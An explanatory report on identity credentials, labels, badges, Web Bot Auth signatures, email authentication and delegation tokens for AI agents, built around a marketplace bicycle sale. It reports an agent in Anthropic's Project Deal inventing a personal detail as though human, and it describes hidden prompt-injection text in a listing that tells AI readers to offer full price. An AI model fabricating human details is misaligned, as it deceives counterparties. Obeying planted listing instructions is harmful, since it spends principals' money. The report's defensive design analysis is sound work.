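# Identity credentials, labels and verification badges for AI agents on platforms shared with people

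## What an identity mark on an AI agent can claim

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or making purchases, with little step-by-step human direction. Agents now do this on marketplaces, social networks and email services that people also use, where recipients often cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote a message. An identity mark is anything attached to an account, message or web request that lets the recipient learn something about the sender. Some marks are meant for software to read, such as a digital signature on a web request, and others for people, such as the words "AI agent" under a profile picture or a check mark beside a name.

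For example, a woman lists a used bicycle on an online marketplace for $200. A few minutes later, the account "Maya R." offers $180 and asks about collecting it on Saturday. An AI agent runs that account. Errand Co., an invented company that sells a shopping assistant, is the agent's operator, which means it runs the software and controls the agent's keys. Maya is the principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for, and she has told it that it may pay up to $200. The seller knows none of this because she sees only the account's name, offer and question.

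In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents built on the company's Claude models spent a week in December 2025 trading the belongings of 69 employees. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without anyone approving them along the way. One agent asked $75 for an old folding bike and sold it for $65. Another, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, excused a late reply by writing that life had been busy since the move to a new place. It had made the detail up, and Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a human online. Unlike the woman with the $200 bicycle, everyone in that market knew that agents did the trading.

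### Five claims, any of which can be true alone

The seller might want to know whether a machine or a person is writing (kind), who runs the account (operator), who it acts for (principal), what it may do (authority) and how it has behaved (standing). The table gives an example of each claim about "Maya R." and a case where only that claim is true.

| Claim | The statement about "Maya R." | A case in which only this statement is true |
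|---|---|---|
| Kind | An AI agent writes the messages. | A swindler's own agent uses Maya's name and a faked record. Its only task is to collect sellers' home addresses. |
| Operator | Errand Co. runs the account. | A clerk at Errand Co. types the offers for the firm's resale business, without permission to buy bicycles, from an account that is one day old. |
| Principal | The account acts for Maya. | Maya's brother types for her on his own phone. She asked him to find out prices and make no offers, and the account has three open disputes. |
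| Authority | The account may pay up to $200 for a used bicycle. | A buyer for a repair shop has the shop's permission to pay that much. She types the offer herself and has invented both the name and the record. |
| Standing | The account has made 40 purchases without a dispute. | A stranger bought the account last week and types the messages. He works for a rival seller who wants him to haggle and never buy. |

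In early 2026 the makers of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, advertised 1.5 million autonomous agents. Fortune (2026) reported that the security firm Wiz traced them to roughly 17,000 people, about 88 agents each, and that the platform could not tell an AI from a human using a script. The site's records could therefore link an account to its owner but could not show whether an AI ran it. The absence of an AI label is not reliable evidence that an account is run by a human either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, examined 30 widely used agents and found that most do not disclose by default that they are AI, to users or third parties.

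An agent's operator and principal are different parties, and their interests may differ. They are easy to confuse because a person who writes her own messages is both. *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), proposes a duty of loyalty for companies that develop or deploy consumer agents. Such a duty would be largely unnecessary if operators always wanted what their customers wanted. If Errand Co. earned a commission on each sale, for example, its agent might settle at $180 when Maya would have held out for $160. The account name adds to the confusion because the agent writes under it as though it were Maya. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors, relays the OpenID Foundation's advice against this practice. The foundation says agents should act openly on a user's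 behalf, prove who they are and what they may do, and remain identifiable as agents.

An agent's authority needs separate evidence, partly because it can change quickly. Maya can cut her limit to $150 without changing the agent's kind, operator or principal. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's permission in a signed mandate specific to the contents of one transaction.

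Standing is the hardest of the five to establish. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps it separate from the identity credential, in a document that makes a bounded claim about reliability. It is hard to tell whose record it is. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the model (the trained weights) from the agent (a deployment with its own instructions and tools), the workload (one running copy) and the delegated identity (what a principal has authorised). If Errand Co. switches to a new model, the account keeps its record of 40 clean purchases, but the old model made them. Records also transfer poorly between tasks. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes an agent with a high reputation for reviewing code and a low one for creative writing, and proposes a separate record for each type of task.

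A mark that makes all five claims (kind, operator, principal, authority and standing) still doesn't show how capable the agent is. Anthropic ran its marketplace in four parallel versions, and in two of them each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker model. The same broken folding bike, with the same seller and buyer, fetched $65 when the stronger model sold it and $38 when the weaker one did. All five claims would have been the same in both sales. People rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) list capability among the things a certificate might state. They add that establishing it would probably require analysing the agent's activity log, and that doing so while protecting privacy is an open problem.

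### Identifiers, credentials, labels and badges

An identifier claims almost nothing by itself, but other claims can be attached to it. According to the *Glossary* of digital identity terms from NIST, the US standards institute, an identifier belongs to only one entity within a given context. The marketplace's internal account number meets that test, but the name "Maya R." does not, because a second account can take the same name. An agent ID combines an identifier for a particular agent with the information linked to it.

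A credential is a statement about an agent or a person that software can verify. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2024), which became a World Wide Web Consortium standard in May 2025, defines it as a set of one or more claims made by an issuer. The issuer vouches for the claims, the holder keeps the credential and presents it when needed, and the relying party (a "verifier" in the standard) checks it and decides what to allow. The claims can describe someone or something other than the holder. Sporny and colleagues give the example of pet owners who hold credentials about their pets. Similarly, an operator's software will often store the credential that describes an agent.

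Labels and verification badges are for the reader, the person who sees a mark and draws a conclusion from it. A label is a visible notice that an account or message is automated or comes from an AI. A verification badge is a visible symbol, often a check mark, that an issuer uses to tell readers it has checked something about an account. The symbol doesn't show what the issuer checked. In the bicycle sale, the seller is a reader and the marketplace is the relying party. She will never open a certificate, so if the marketplace's software skips a check, nobody does it.

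### What a digital signature proves

Most of the credentials in question rely on digital signatures. The operator's software first generates two related keys, which are in effect very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and can hand the public key to anyone. To sign an offer, it runs a calculation on the exact text with the private key, and the result is a string of data, the signature. The marketplace then runs a second calculation, which has only two possible answers:

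signature = Sign(private key, message)

Verify(public key, message, signature) = valid or invalid

If anyone changes the offer from $180 to $190 in transit, the signature check fails. IEEE's *Digital signatures* explains that signing requires the private key, while checking requires only the public one. The marketplace can therefore check Errand Co.'s signatures without being able to forge them. Operators can sign web requests and email on the same principle.

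A valid signature proves that someone who could use that private key signed exactly this text. The marketplace can also show the signature to others as evidence, for instance in a dispute, because the signer cannot easily disown it. Chen, Moody and colleagues (2023) call this property non-repudiation in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*.

A public key is only a number, so the marketplace needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to Errand Co. The usual reason is a certificate, in which a certificate authority (an organisation that vouches for keys) signs a statement tying the key to an identifier. The marketplace then has to trust the authority. Even then, a successful check doesn't show who is using the secret. Wiz could read about 1.5 million access tokens in Moltbook's database, each a string that the site accepted as an agent's proof of identity. According to the Institute for Security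 and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*, an attacker with one of these tokens could edit or delete posts as that agent. A signing key is safer than a token because its owner never has to send it anywhere, but a thief who copies the key can sign as well as the owner can. Many operators also share secrets among their own agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 45.6% of organisations running agents on shared keys, and for those agents a successful check only narrows the sender down to a group.

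NIST notes that a signature also does not keep a message secret or show that it is new. Someone who records a signed $180 offer can send it again next week, and the signature will still verify. This is why protocols add the time and a never-repeated number to the text before signing.

The most important gap for anyone who designs marks is between verification and truth. Sporny and colleagues write that "[v]erifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." In their usage, verification establishes that a statement is authentic and current. The relying party then decides, by its own rules, whether to believe the issuer on the subject in question. An Agent Card, for example, is a file in which an operator describes its own agent under Google's A2A protocol, which lets agents find and call one another. The operator can sign the card, and the signature will verify,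 but Otsuka and colleagues point out that no third party confirms the contents, so a dishonest operator can publish whatever it likes.

Otsuka and colleagues also observe that current methods authenticate the container but don't examine the agent's content. For example, the bicycle listing could include an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI that reads it to offer the full price. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If it works, Errand Co.'s software will sign an offer of $200, and the signature will be valid.

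### Why software and people need separate designs

The marketplace's software can look up a key, read an expiry time and consult a list of revoked credentials for every message, while the seller is glancing at a phone. A design that works for one will usually fail the other, partly because the seller needs something brief.

The marketplace needs some information that the seller must not see. It has to have Maya's ceiling of $200 to confirm that the offer is within her permission, but if the seller sees that figure, she will turn down $180 and wait for more. The protocol therefore has to carry the number, while the screen should show at most that the buyer has authorised this offer. The same applies to names. Chan and colleagues stress that linking an identity to an agent does not mean publishing it. A trusted intermediary could hold Maya's legal name in case of legal action, and the seller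 could learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent.

A sound credential can lead to a misleading badge without anyone cheating. Suppose that Errand Co. signs the offer, and the marketplace successfully checks the signature, the certificate and the expiry date, then puts its standard blue check mark beside "Maya R." The software has established that Errand Co.'s key signed the message. The seller may well conclude that Maya R. is a real person typing, that the marketplace has seen her papers and perhaps that she pays on time. A claim about the operator has turned into claims about kind, principal and standing. The party vouching has also changed, because Errand Co. answers for the signature but the marketplace is the issuer of the check mark, whether or not it meant to be. The label "AI agent, run by Errand Co." would have been more accurate.

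However well a badge is worded, it is unreliable if the issuer's checks are poor or if untrustworthy parties seek it out. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. They cite evidence that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

### Questions for the designer, in order

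The order matters because each answer limits the next.

1. Which claim is the mark for? It helps to write the claim out as a full sentence with a subject, such as "Errand Co. runs the agent that sent this message". "Verified" is not a sentence of that kind.

2. Who checks it, and when? The marketplace's software can check a signature at the moment of the offer, and the seller cannot. If the mark exists only on the screen, then probably nobody checks it.

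3. Who issues it? The issuer has to be in a position to know, and the party doing the checking has to accept its word. Maya knows what she has permitted. The marketplace knows how the account has behaved there, though not elsewhere. Kind is the awkward case, since a person can always type into an account that an operator has registered as an agent's, and an issuer may have little to go on except the operator's word.

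4. What do people see? The designer has to choose the wording, and also where the mark sits, because a check mark next to a name looks like a claim about the name.

5. How does the issuer withdraw it? Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0*, describe a standard list in which issuers can publish that a credential is suspended or revoked. The harder part is deciding when to use it. Chan and colleagues treat that as an open question, and note that claims about an agent's future behaviour could go out of date the longer it runs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* asks model developers to signal material changes to a model, so that issuers can check the agent again. Withdrawal also has to reach the screen. If Maya buys a different bicycle on Friday, the marketplace must refuse further offers under the old permission, and it must also take the notice off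 the $180 offer that the seller still has open on her phone.

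## Proving which operator sent a web request or an email

When Errand Co.'s agent offers $180 for the bicycle, the marketplace receives an HTTP request, the block of text that a program sends to a website to fetch a page or submit a form. The request begins with a few lines called headers, and one of them, User-Agent, names the program. For decades websites have recognised automated visitors by that name and by the IP address, the number that identifies the sending machine on the network.

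The name in a web request's User-Agent header is weak evidence of who sent it, because anyone can type anything there. A swindler's script can call itself ErrandBot. The header also causes trouble for honest operators. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes an agent that drives the Chromium browser. The agent has to identify itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, but its operator also wants sites to tell it apart from ordinary visitors.

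An IP address is harder to fake, but it identifies a machine, and many operators rent theirs. The cloud company owns the address, the operator republishes it in its own list, and little links that list to the business using the machine. Cloud companies also share addresses between customers and reassign them, so a list of approved addresses is out of date within about a week, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). An operator can buy its own addresses, but they are expensive and may carry a bad reputation from a previous owner. Errand Co. could instead agree on a password with every website it visits. That might work for a few partners, but the password could leak from any site that holds it, so each added site increases the risk.

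### How a site checks a signed request

The Web Bot Auth protocol lets an agent sign its web requests so that a site can connect them to an internet address where the operator publishes its keys. It adds a few rules to HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard from February 2024 for signing web requests. The current version is Meunier and Major's draft of September 2026.

Before its agent sends anything, Errand Co. puts its public key in a file called a key directory. The file normally sits at a fixed path, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`, on a domain the company controls, so any site can find it. The site fetches the file over an encrypted connection that confirms the domain's name, which shows that whoever controls the domain published the key.

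The agent's software next chooses which parts of the request to sign. It writes the name and value of each part on a separate line, adds a last line with the time window and other parameters, and signs the resulting text with the private key. The bicycle offer might look like this, with capital letters standing in for long strings of characters:

```
POST /listings/4471/offers HTTP/1.1
Host: market.example
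Content-Digest: sha-256=:HASH-OF-THE-BODY:
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.errandco.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796310000;expires=1796310060;
    keyid="FINGERPRINT-OF-THE-PUBLIC-KEY";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:THE-SIGNATURE:

{"offer": 180, "message": "Could I collect it on Saturday?"}
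```

| Part of the request | What it does |
|---|---|
| First two lines | Submit an offer on listing 4471 at market.example. |
| Content-Digest | Gives a hash, a short fingerprint of the last line (the body). Changing 180 to 190 would change the hash. |
| Signature-Agent | Points to the domain where the marketplace can find Errand Co.'s keys. |
| Signature-Input, in brackets | Lists the signed parts: the method (POST), the site's domain, the path, the hash and the Signature-Agent value. |
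| created, expires | Set the time window in seconds since the start of 1970. This one runs for a minute from 15:00 UTC on 3 December 2026. |
| keyid | Picks out one of the published keys. Software computes it from the key, so the operator cannot choose it freely. |
| tag | Marks the signature as a Web Bot Auth signature, so that software can ignore signatures made for other purposes. |
| Signature | Holds the signature itself. |

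The marketplace's software reads these headers when the request arrives and can skip any signature without the right tag. It looks for the matching key among the keys it already holds for agents.errandco.example, and fetches the directory if the key isn't there. It then rebuilds the signed text from the request, verifies the signature against the public key and checks that the current time falls inside the window.

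Meunier and Major want sites to distinguish three outcomes. A request is verified if everything matches, and invalid if the signature check fails or the request falls outside the time window. It is unverified if the site cannot get the key, perhaps because Errand Co.'s server is down. An unverified request is not evidence of fraud, and the site should treat it like an unsigned one.

If the marketplace looked up keys by fingerprint alone, a swindler could impersonate another operator. Suppose he has already visited under his own domain, so his key is on file. He then signs a request with that key but puts Errand Co.'s domain in the Signature-Agent header. The marketplace's software finds the key by its fingerprint, verifies the signature, and logs a visit from Errand Co. The company has no way to notice, because nobody fetched its directory. The draft therefore requires software to look up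 the address and the key as a pair.

The draft requires agents to sign only the site's domain and the Signature-Agent value, much less than is signed in the example. Such a signature is valid for any page, method or body on that site until it expires, so someone who obtained one of the agent's requests could attach its signature to a $200 offer on another listing. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Rijo reports that Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, suggests about a minute because it does not check whether it has seen a signature before.

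For a marketplace, the most important choice is whether the signature covers the body of the request, because the body contains the price. If the body is unsigned, someone could change the price without invalidating the signature. The draft makes signing the body optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages and has no body. A marketplace can require it by rejecting offers with an unsigned body and sending back a list of the parts it wants signed.

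### Where the standard stands and who uses it

Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. Their text is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets most of the internet's technical standards. Cloudflare proposed the protocol in May 2025, the IETF chartered a working group that October, and the group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026. It expires on 5 March 2027 unless the authors replace it. The group's charter, on the IETF's page *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, set a target date of April 2026 for sending a finished specification to the body that approves standards, so the work is late.

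Disagreement about the protocol's purpose caused part of the delay. At a meeting in Montréal in November 2025, several participants wanted to define the problem before discussing solutions, according to the IETF's minutes (2025). One of them suggested mutual TLS as a less resource-intensive method, in which the client proves its identity while opening the encrypted connection, before it sends any request. Meunier and Major's choice to sign the request itself has an advantage for sites behind a filtering service, because the signature stays with the request when the filter forwards it, whereas the client's connection ends at the filter.

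Some companies already sign their agents' requests, although the standard for doing so is unfinished. Google signs some requests from Google-Agent, which fetches pages for its AI agents, under the name agent.bot.goog. Its guide *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises sites to keep checking IP addresses and User-Agent strings as well. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, as does the browser that Amazon rents to agent developers through its Bedrock AgentCore service. Meta appears to have started around 12 October 2026, without announcing it, with its personal assistant Muse and one of its search crawlers. Rijo credits the discovery to Jérôme Segura of the bot-detection firm DataDome, who saw signatures on only a small number of Meta's requests.

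Cloudflare verifies signatures across its network, and DataDome verifies them for its customers. Rijo also lists Vercel, Shopify and Stytch among the companies that support the protocol. Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes on it. Google and Meta still send unsigned traffic, so a site can't conclude that a visitor claiming to be from either company is an impostor just because the request has no signature.

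From a signature, the marketplace learns where to find Errand Co.'s key but almost nothing about Errand Co. itself. The proposed Signature Agent Card would supply some of the missing information. It is a small file in which an operator gives its agent's name, a contact address, a link to its keys and a page about what the agent does (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*). Other fields give the expected number of requests and whether the agent obeys robots.txt, the file in which sites ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages. A field called "trigger" distinguishes requests initiated by a user from autonomous crawling. Errand Co.'s card would mark its requests as initiated by a user but would not identify the user.

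The contact address may be the most useful field, since a site could write to someone about a misbehaving visitor before blocking that visitor. However, everything on the card is the operator's own claim, and Guerreiro and colleagues forbid software to treat the fields as verified behaviour. The proposal is also less settled than the protocol. The working group had not adopted it when version 04 appeared on 27 October 2026, and several field formats are still marked "to be decided". That version assumes rules for the Signature-Agent header that differ from those in the September draft, so anyone building on either text should expect changes.

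### What the three email checks prove

Email has the same weakness as the web, because a sender can write any address in the From line. To guard against forged addresses, mail servers use three checks, all of which rely on records that a domain's owner publishes in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names.

An SPF (Sender Policy Framework) record lists the machines allowed to send mail for a domain. The receiving server compares the connecting machine's IP address with the list. A pass proves that an approved machine delivered the message. But SPF checks the domain in the return path, a normally hidden address that receives undeliverable mail, and that domain can differ from the one in the From line. SPF also tends to fail when someone forwards a message, because the forwarding machine is not on the original domain's list.

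DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) works much like Web Bot Auth. The sending server signs the body and a chosen set of headers, and the receiving server fetches the public key from DNS. A pass proves that someone with the signing domain's key signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. Again, the signing domain need not be the author's. *Proposed W3C Charter* (xueyuan, 2024), an announcement sent through an IETF mailing list, has an author at w3.org but a signature from ietf.org. The signature covers the date, subject and From line, among other headers, so a pass ties them to the mailing list's domain rather than the author's.

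DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) closes this gap. It requires the domain in the From line to match one that passed SPF or DKIM, or to share a parent domain with it. The signature from ietf.org would not count towards DMARC for w3.org. The domain's owner also publishes what it wants receivers to do with mail that fails, such as putting it in the spam folder or rejecting it. A DMARC pass is the closest email comes to proving that the visible domain is genuine, and some mail programs show a brand logo or a check mark for it.

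### Why an agent in its principal's mailbox passes

Suppose Maya connects her mailbox, maya@post.example, to Errand Co.'s assistant so it can arrange the collection. The agent emails the seller through her account. Her mail provider's server delivers the message, so SPF passes. The provider signs it, as it does all its customers' mail, so DKIM passes. The From line shows post.example, which matches the authenticated domain, so DMARC passes.

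All three results are correct. The message came from post.example, and Maya had given the agent access. But the checks verify only the domain, and Errand Co. doesn't appear in the record. The checks don't identify Maya either. The provider signs messages for millions of customers in the same way, and only its login system stops one customer from writing as another.

The mail provider is often the only party that could tell whether Maya or Errand Co.'s agent sent an email. If Errand Co.'s software connects with an access token issued for that purpose, the provider can distinguish the agent's messages from those Maya types in the provider's app, and could mark them. It can't do this if the agent clicks through Maya's mailbox in her own browser. In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) warns public services and businesses about the same problem on the web, where some cloud agents sign their traffic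 and others work inside a customer's logged-in session and look just like the customer.

An operator that wants to be recognisable can give its agent an address on its own domain, such as maya@agents.errandco.example. The three checks then authenticate Errand Co.'s domain. However, the seller gets mail from an address she doesn't know, and Maya has to look for the replies outside her usual inbox.

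Email also has a header for declaring automation, Auto-Submitted, which dates from 2004. Its value is "auto-generated" for messages that software sends by itself and "auto-replied" for automatic answers. The IETF's *WG Action*, the message that announced the Web Bot Auth working group, is marked "auto-generated". The header exists mainly to stop mail loops, in which two out-of-office programs keep answering each other, so it doesn't distinguish an AI agent from a script that sends receipts. Operators don't have to include it, and mail programs rarely display it. An agent therefore has to disclose that it is an AI in the text of the message.

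The header's old purpose also makes it a poor fit for negotiation, because the standard tells automatic responders not to answer mail that carries it. If the seller also had an agent and both operators followed the rule strictly, Maya's agent would make its offer and never get a reply. It still makes sense to set the header on one-way notices, and other software can use it to sort them.

### The limits of a valid signature

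A swindler can register errandco-agents.example, publish a key directory there and set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC correctly, and his requests and mail will pass every check. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature shows "nothing about who operates the Agent". It identifies only an address and a key that belongs with it. The marketplace needs another reason to believe the address is Errand Co.'s, such as the company having given it when signing a contract.

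A signature can also fail to identify the operator when an agent runs on rented infrastructure. According to Rijo, Amazon signs its agent browser's traffic with one key for the whole service and plans separate keys for customers. Until it has them, a site that receives a request from that browser can tell that it came through Amazon, but not which customer runs the agent. The draft allows two signatures on one request, one from the agent's operator and one from the company that supplies the browser. The second signature proves only that the browser company forwarded a request bearing the first, not that the operator authorised the browser to act for it.

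Passing an email authentication check is weak evidence of good conduct, because spammers can own domains and sign their mail too. The headers of *Thank you and follow up* (McKenna, 2025), an ordinary message to the Web Bot Auth mailing list, show how little weight one spam filter gave a pass. A score of five points would have marked the message as spam. The SPF pass subtracted 0.001 points, and the DKIM results together subtracted 0.2. A signature does give a site a stable name to which it can attach its own experience of the sender. This works better for rewarding good operators than for punishing bad ones, who can drop a domain and start again under another.

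The protocol does not check whether an offer is authorized, so one above Maya's limit would also verify. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares the web's new identity layer to learning who is knocking without learning whether to open the door.

The signature also doesn't distinguish between an operator's customers. If one of them uses the assistant to harass sellers, a marketplace that can see only Errand Co.'s name has to block all of its customers or none. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that hide the user from the server. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports a remedy called a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. A coalition whose members have not yet been named is taking agent identity to the IETF. The existing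 working group can't easily take on this work because its charter excludes authenticating the end user.

Meunier and Major write that a site cannot tell from a missing signature whether a visitor is automated, human or evading anything. Most web requests are unsigned, whether they come from people, older programs or agents whose operators want to go unnoticed. A missing Auto-Submitted header in an email is equally uninformative. It would be a mistake for the marketplace to label every account that sends unsigned requests a "human buyer", because a dishonest operator could then get the label by leaving its agent's requests unsigned.

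### Do large network companies become gatekeepers?

Any website can check a signature, but Rijo reports that checking usually happens at a proxy, a server that a company such as Cloudflare runs in front of its customers' sites. Cloudflare requires operators to register their key directories before it counts their traffic as verified. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* accepts signatures as the right building block but objects to Cloudflare's list of verified operators. An operator has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and it drops off the list when its traffic goes quiet.

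A small operator such as Errand Co. can sign its requests correctly from its first day and still look like an unknown bot to every site that relies on the list. If those sites turn unknown bots away, it may never reach the volume that would get it listed. Google does not have this problem. Cloudflare also has a financial interest. On 1 July 2025, the day it added signatures to its verified bots programme, it began testing a service that lets sites charge crawlers for access. At the Montréal meeting, one participant said he expected the overall effect on the web to be negative.

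The reply is that the protocol gives no company this position. Meunier and Major designed it to work between an operator and a site that have never dealt with each other. The operator publishes keys on its own domain, and the site can fetch and check them without asking anyone else. Under Guerreiro and colleagues' design, anybody can publish a list of signing agents, even as a text file on GitHub, and a site can add an agent to its own list by hand. The working group's charter requires it to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and to address effects on the openness of the web. The IETF's agenda for the group's July 2026 meeting gave 40 minutes each to the main draft and to a separate proposal for authenticating bots anonymously.

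This answers the objection as far as checking signatures goes, but it doesn't settle who will judge which operators to trust. A signature yields a domain name. Somebody still has to decide which domains deserve access, and a busy site will probably buy that decision from the company that already filters its traffic. The group's charter excludes reputation, so the standard won't provide an alternative to those companies' judgments. Email is a discouraging precedent, because anyone can set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC, yet a handful of large mailbox providers decide whose messages reach most inboxes.

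The bicycle marketplace can at least avoid adding to the problem by checking signatures itself, or by having its proxy report the result of the check separately from the proxy company's opinion of the operator. It would then treat a company with a valid signature that is on nobody's list as a newcomer, perhaps with a low hourly limit on offers until it has a track record.

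## Proving whom an agent acts for and what it may do

A valid signature on the bicycle offer ties it to Errand Co.'s domain, but doesn't show whether Maya exists, whether she asked for a bicycle or how much she agreed to pay. Many agents avoid these questions through impersonation, where the agent logs in as Maya and appears to the marketplace to be her. The alternative is delegation, where the agent presents its own identity and a grant from Maya stating what she has allowed it to do.

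Impersonation is popular because it needs no cooperation from the website. Maya types her password into Errand Co.'s app, or lets the agent take over a browser where she is already logged in, and the agent clicks through the pages as she would. It can then do everything Maya can do on the site, including changing her address and reading her old messages, even though she only wanted it to buy a bicycle. If a purchase goes wrong, the marketplace's records show that Maya made it. She can tell the agent to stay under $180, but the marketplace never sees that instruction, so it can't enforce it.

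Ordinary software has used delegation for more than a decade. OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets a person give one service limited access to an account at another without handing over the password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a calendar service that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The traveller logs in at the airline and approves the request. The calendar service then receives an access token that only lets it read the itinerary. OpenID Connect adds an ID token, a signed statement of who logged in, which an OpenID Provider such as Google issues after checking the login.

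An access token that names only the user would make the agent look like Maya again. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, therefore recommends tokens that name both. One field holds the person who delegated the task and another the agent that carries it out, so from the first step the marketplace's log records the two separately.

### Three tokens and who signs them

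In South and colleagues' design, Maya first logs in at her OpenID Provider. She then registers the agent there, which Errand Co.'s software could do in the background when she sets up the assistant. Finally, she issues a delegation token, which the design adds to the existing standards.

| Token | What it states | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Who Maya is, exactly as in an everyday login | The OpenID Provider |
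| Agent's ID token | An identifier for the agent and, optionally, its documentation, capabilities, limits and links to other AI systems | The design names no signer. The OpenID Provider is the likeliest, since it registers the agent. |
| Delegation token | What this agent may do for Maya, within which limits and until when | Maya |

The delegation token refers to the other two, for instance by including a hash of each, so nobody can attach Maya's grant to a different agent. It can also give an address where services check whether she has cancelled the grant, and another where they log what the agent did.

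Maya has to sign the delegation token herself, because otherwise the marketplace would have only Errand Co.'s word that she agreed. If the company held her signing key, a dishonest employee or a hacker could write grants in her name. Few people have knowingly managed a signing key, but many already use passkeys, the replacement for passwords standardised by the FIDO Alliance, an industry body. A passkey is a private key that a phone unlocks with a fingerprint or a face, and a similar key could approve grants. Since a passkey works only with the site it was made for, Maya's provider would probably have to check her approval and vouch for it to the marketplace.

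South and colleagues concede that the provider could use this information to follow an agent from service to service and build a profile of its user. The provider could give Maya a different identifier at each site, which would make her harder to track but the system more complex. Verifiable credentials would remove the need for a central provider and let her reveal only the facts a marketplace needs, but the software for renewing and cancelling them is less mature.

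Maya's instructions also have to be translated into rules that software can enforce. She might say, "Find me a decent used bike by tomorrow, no more than $180." South and colleagues propose that a language model translate such an instruction into a structured permission, which the user reviews and ordinary software enforces. The marketplace can check a price, a category and a time, but it can't check "decent", which remains guidance for the agent. The model can also make mistakes in the translation, and users may miss them in review. An attacker who can add text to the model's input might even cause it to write a wider permission than Maya gave.

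### One purchase of up to $180 within 24 hours

Suppose that Maya lowers her limit from $200 to $180 and authorises a single purchase. Her delegation token might contain the following, with invented field names:

```
granted by:     Maya                 (HASH-OF-HER-ID-TOKEN)
granted to:     Errand Co.'s agent   (HASH-OF-ITS-ID-TOKEN)
task:           buy one used bicycle
marketplace:    market.example
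price limit:    180 USD, fees included
valid:          3 Dec 2026 14:30 UTC to 4 Dec 2026 14:30 UTC
sub-agents:     not allowed
cancellations:  https://id.example/grants/8812
signature:      MAYA'S-SIGNATURE
```

The agent sends this with the two ID tokens and its offer. The marketplace's software then makes seven checks:

1. The key that signed the request belongs to the agent named in the grant. Without this check, anyone who copied the grant could use it.
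2. The signatures on all three tokens are valid, and the marketplace accepts the provider that vouches for Maya.
3. The hashes in the grant match the two ID tokens.
4. The grant is for this marketplace.
5. The current time falls inside the 24 hours, and Maya has not cancelled.
6. Nobody has already bought a bicycle with this grant.
7. The listing is a used bicycle, and the total price is at most $180.

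The limit of one purchase depends on the fourth check. If the grant named no marketplace, the agent could use it to buy Maya a bicycle at each of three sites, because each site would have no record of its use elsewhere.

An offer of $190 passes the first six checks but fails the last. The marketplace rejects it before the seller sees it and returns an error to the agent, which can ask Maya for a new grant. South describes an OpenID standard for such cases, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, which lets an agent send a request to the user's phone and wait for an answer. A buyer's fee of $5 would also push the original $180 offer over Maya's limit, which includes fees. If the grant didn't mention fees, the marketplace would have to guess whether the limit included them.

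The price check works even if someone has tricked the agent. Hidden text in the listing might cause it to offer $500, but the marketplace would still refuse anything above $180. However, the grant only limits how much Maya can lose. The same text could make her agent pay $180 for a bicycle worth $90, and every check would pass.

The limit may also matter in court. South and colleagues explain that under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for acts that a reasonable outsider believes she authorised, even if she didn't. A marketplace that has only a logged-in session could argue that it had good reason to think Maya agreed to $190. That argument is much harder to make if the marketplace has a signed limit of $180 on file, though how courts will apply agency law to AI agents is still uncertain.

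If the agent makes an offer after its grant expires, the fifth check fails. It is harder to handle an offer that the agent makes on Thursday and the seller accepts on Friday evening, four hours after Maya's permission ran out. The marketplace should remove the offer from the seller's screen at 14:30, when the grant expires, and check the grant again when the seller accepts. Errand Co. can't add a day on its own, because any change to the grant would invalidate Maya's signature.

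Now suppose Errand Co.'s agent passes the payment to a sub-agent, a specialist program run by another company. If the sub-agent presents Maya's grant, the first check fails because the sub-agent's key is not the one in the grant. Errand Co. could lend it the right key, but that would be impersonation again, this time of the agent. Errand Co.'s agent should instead issue a second grant that allows the sub-agent to pay for listing 4471, up to $180, by six o'clock on Thursday. The marketplace would then trace the grants back to Maya and check that none allows more than the one before it. In this case it would refuse the payment because Maya's grant rules out sub-agents.

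### Problems the OpenID Foundation's paper leaves open

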